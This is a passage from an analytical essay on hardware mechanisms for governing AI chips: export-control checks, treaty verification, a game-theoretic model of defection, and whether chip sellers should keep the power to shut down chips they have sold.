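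Chips already in use are a bigger obstacle. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips are robust, and physical flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore propose putting some checks in separate devices, such as power meters or taps on the cables between chips, which both sides could inspect and owners could add to existing data centres. These devices give less precise results, and engineers have not yet solved several problems in interpreting the results.

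### From export checks to an agreement

Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls give governments a chance to test methods they may later need for an international agreement on AI. They are right about the engineering. If inspectors and landmark servers cannot track chips in Malaysia, nobody should rely on them to monitor a treaty between the United States and China.

Conditional sales would not test the political part of a treaty. BIS, exporters, chip owners or BIS-accredited auditors would carry out every proposed check, and all of the checks would serve American rules. Under a treaty, American data centres would have to accept inspection too. The checks would also have to cover chips that China makes for itself, which American export rules do not reach. Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors who concentrated on declared facilities missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme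 in the late 1980s. A registry of exported Nvidia chips would similarly miss an undeclared data centre full of Huawei chips.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rivals would keep such an agreement. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, winning an AI race a value of 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state that breaks the agreement first can expect:

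1.5 × 0.9 × its chance of winning

That exceeds 1 only if the state has about a three-in-four chance of winning. Quick detection helps because it leaves a cheating state less time to build a lead. But the result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

They conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules themselves. The other side could respond at once if a report exposed cheating, whereas a state could secretly break the locks on its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. This is a good reason to prefer reporting mechanisms, in addition to the buyer's fear of being cut off.

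In the model, each side can punish the other by leaving the agreement. China could do that to some extent, but a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur could not, because its departure would barely affect the United States as long as demand for chips exceeds supply. Mutual checks may therefore protect a powerful rival better than a small, cooperative customer, which would depend more on published criteria and a right of appeal.

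### Should the seller keep control?

The best argument for lasting control is that nobody knows what a chip sold today will be able to do by the time it wears out. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Suppose the computing needed to train a particular model halves every year. A data centre that would need eight months to train it in 2026 could train it in one month by 2029 with the same chips. If the seller had fixed its terms based on what the data centre could do in 2026, it would have allowed more than it intended.

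*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* makes a related case for flexible controls. Chipmakers need years to change their hardware, so governments may want the tools in place before they know which risks will justify using them. It also suggests that officials might need extremely high confidence in their monitoring before giving up export controls on countries they see as adversaries. On this view, a promise only to loosen the rules is hard to defend, because the seller could not respond to evidence of a new danger. Aarne and Petrie add that if owners could refuse updates, nobody could make them install a security fix.

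The best argument that control would not last is that it works only while buyers stay. The buyer described earlier faces a 10% yearly risk of a cut-off. Suppose a rival's chips are worth half as much as Nvidia's today but gain ten percentage points a year. If the seller can disable installed chips, the buyer should switch when the rival's chips reach 66% of the value of Nvidia's, after about a year and a half. If the seller can only stop deliveries, the buyer should wait until they reach 92%, after about four years. The off-switch would therefore shorten the seller's influence over that customer by more than two years. Once the customer had left, the seller would also stop receiving location reports and customer lists from it, and the rival would have more money to improve its chips.

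Supporters of control can reply that some buyers will turn to alternatives whatever the seller promises, so concessions to them might achieve little. Europe kept building Galileo after the United States stopped blurring the GPS signal, and China has strong reasons to make its own chips. This argument is persuasive for the Chinese government, but much less so for a private cloud company in Malaysia, which has no domestic rival to Nvidia to favour and wants the best machines it can reliably get.

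Supporters of sharing can reply that a seller could respond to changing risks by applying stricter terms to each new sale, without keeping unlimited power over chips it has already sold. If a buyer replaces a fifth of its chips every year, the new terms would cover 40% of its fleet after two years and all of it after five. The buyer would know the terms for each chip when it paid. The seller would have to wait for the new terms to cover the whole fleet, but it would still control future sales.

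Two years could be too long if a serious danger appeared within months. A seller worried about this might want an emergency power to shut down installed chips, which would revive the buyer's fear of a shutdown. Requiring a second signature from another government would reduce that fear. If that government agreed to only half of the shutdowns the seller wanted, a chip's yearly risk of shutdown would fall from 10% to 5%, and its expected life would rise from 3.7 to 4.3 years. Both the buyer and the US Congress would have to trust the second signatory, and Baker and colleagues leave open which organisations should do such a job.
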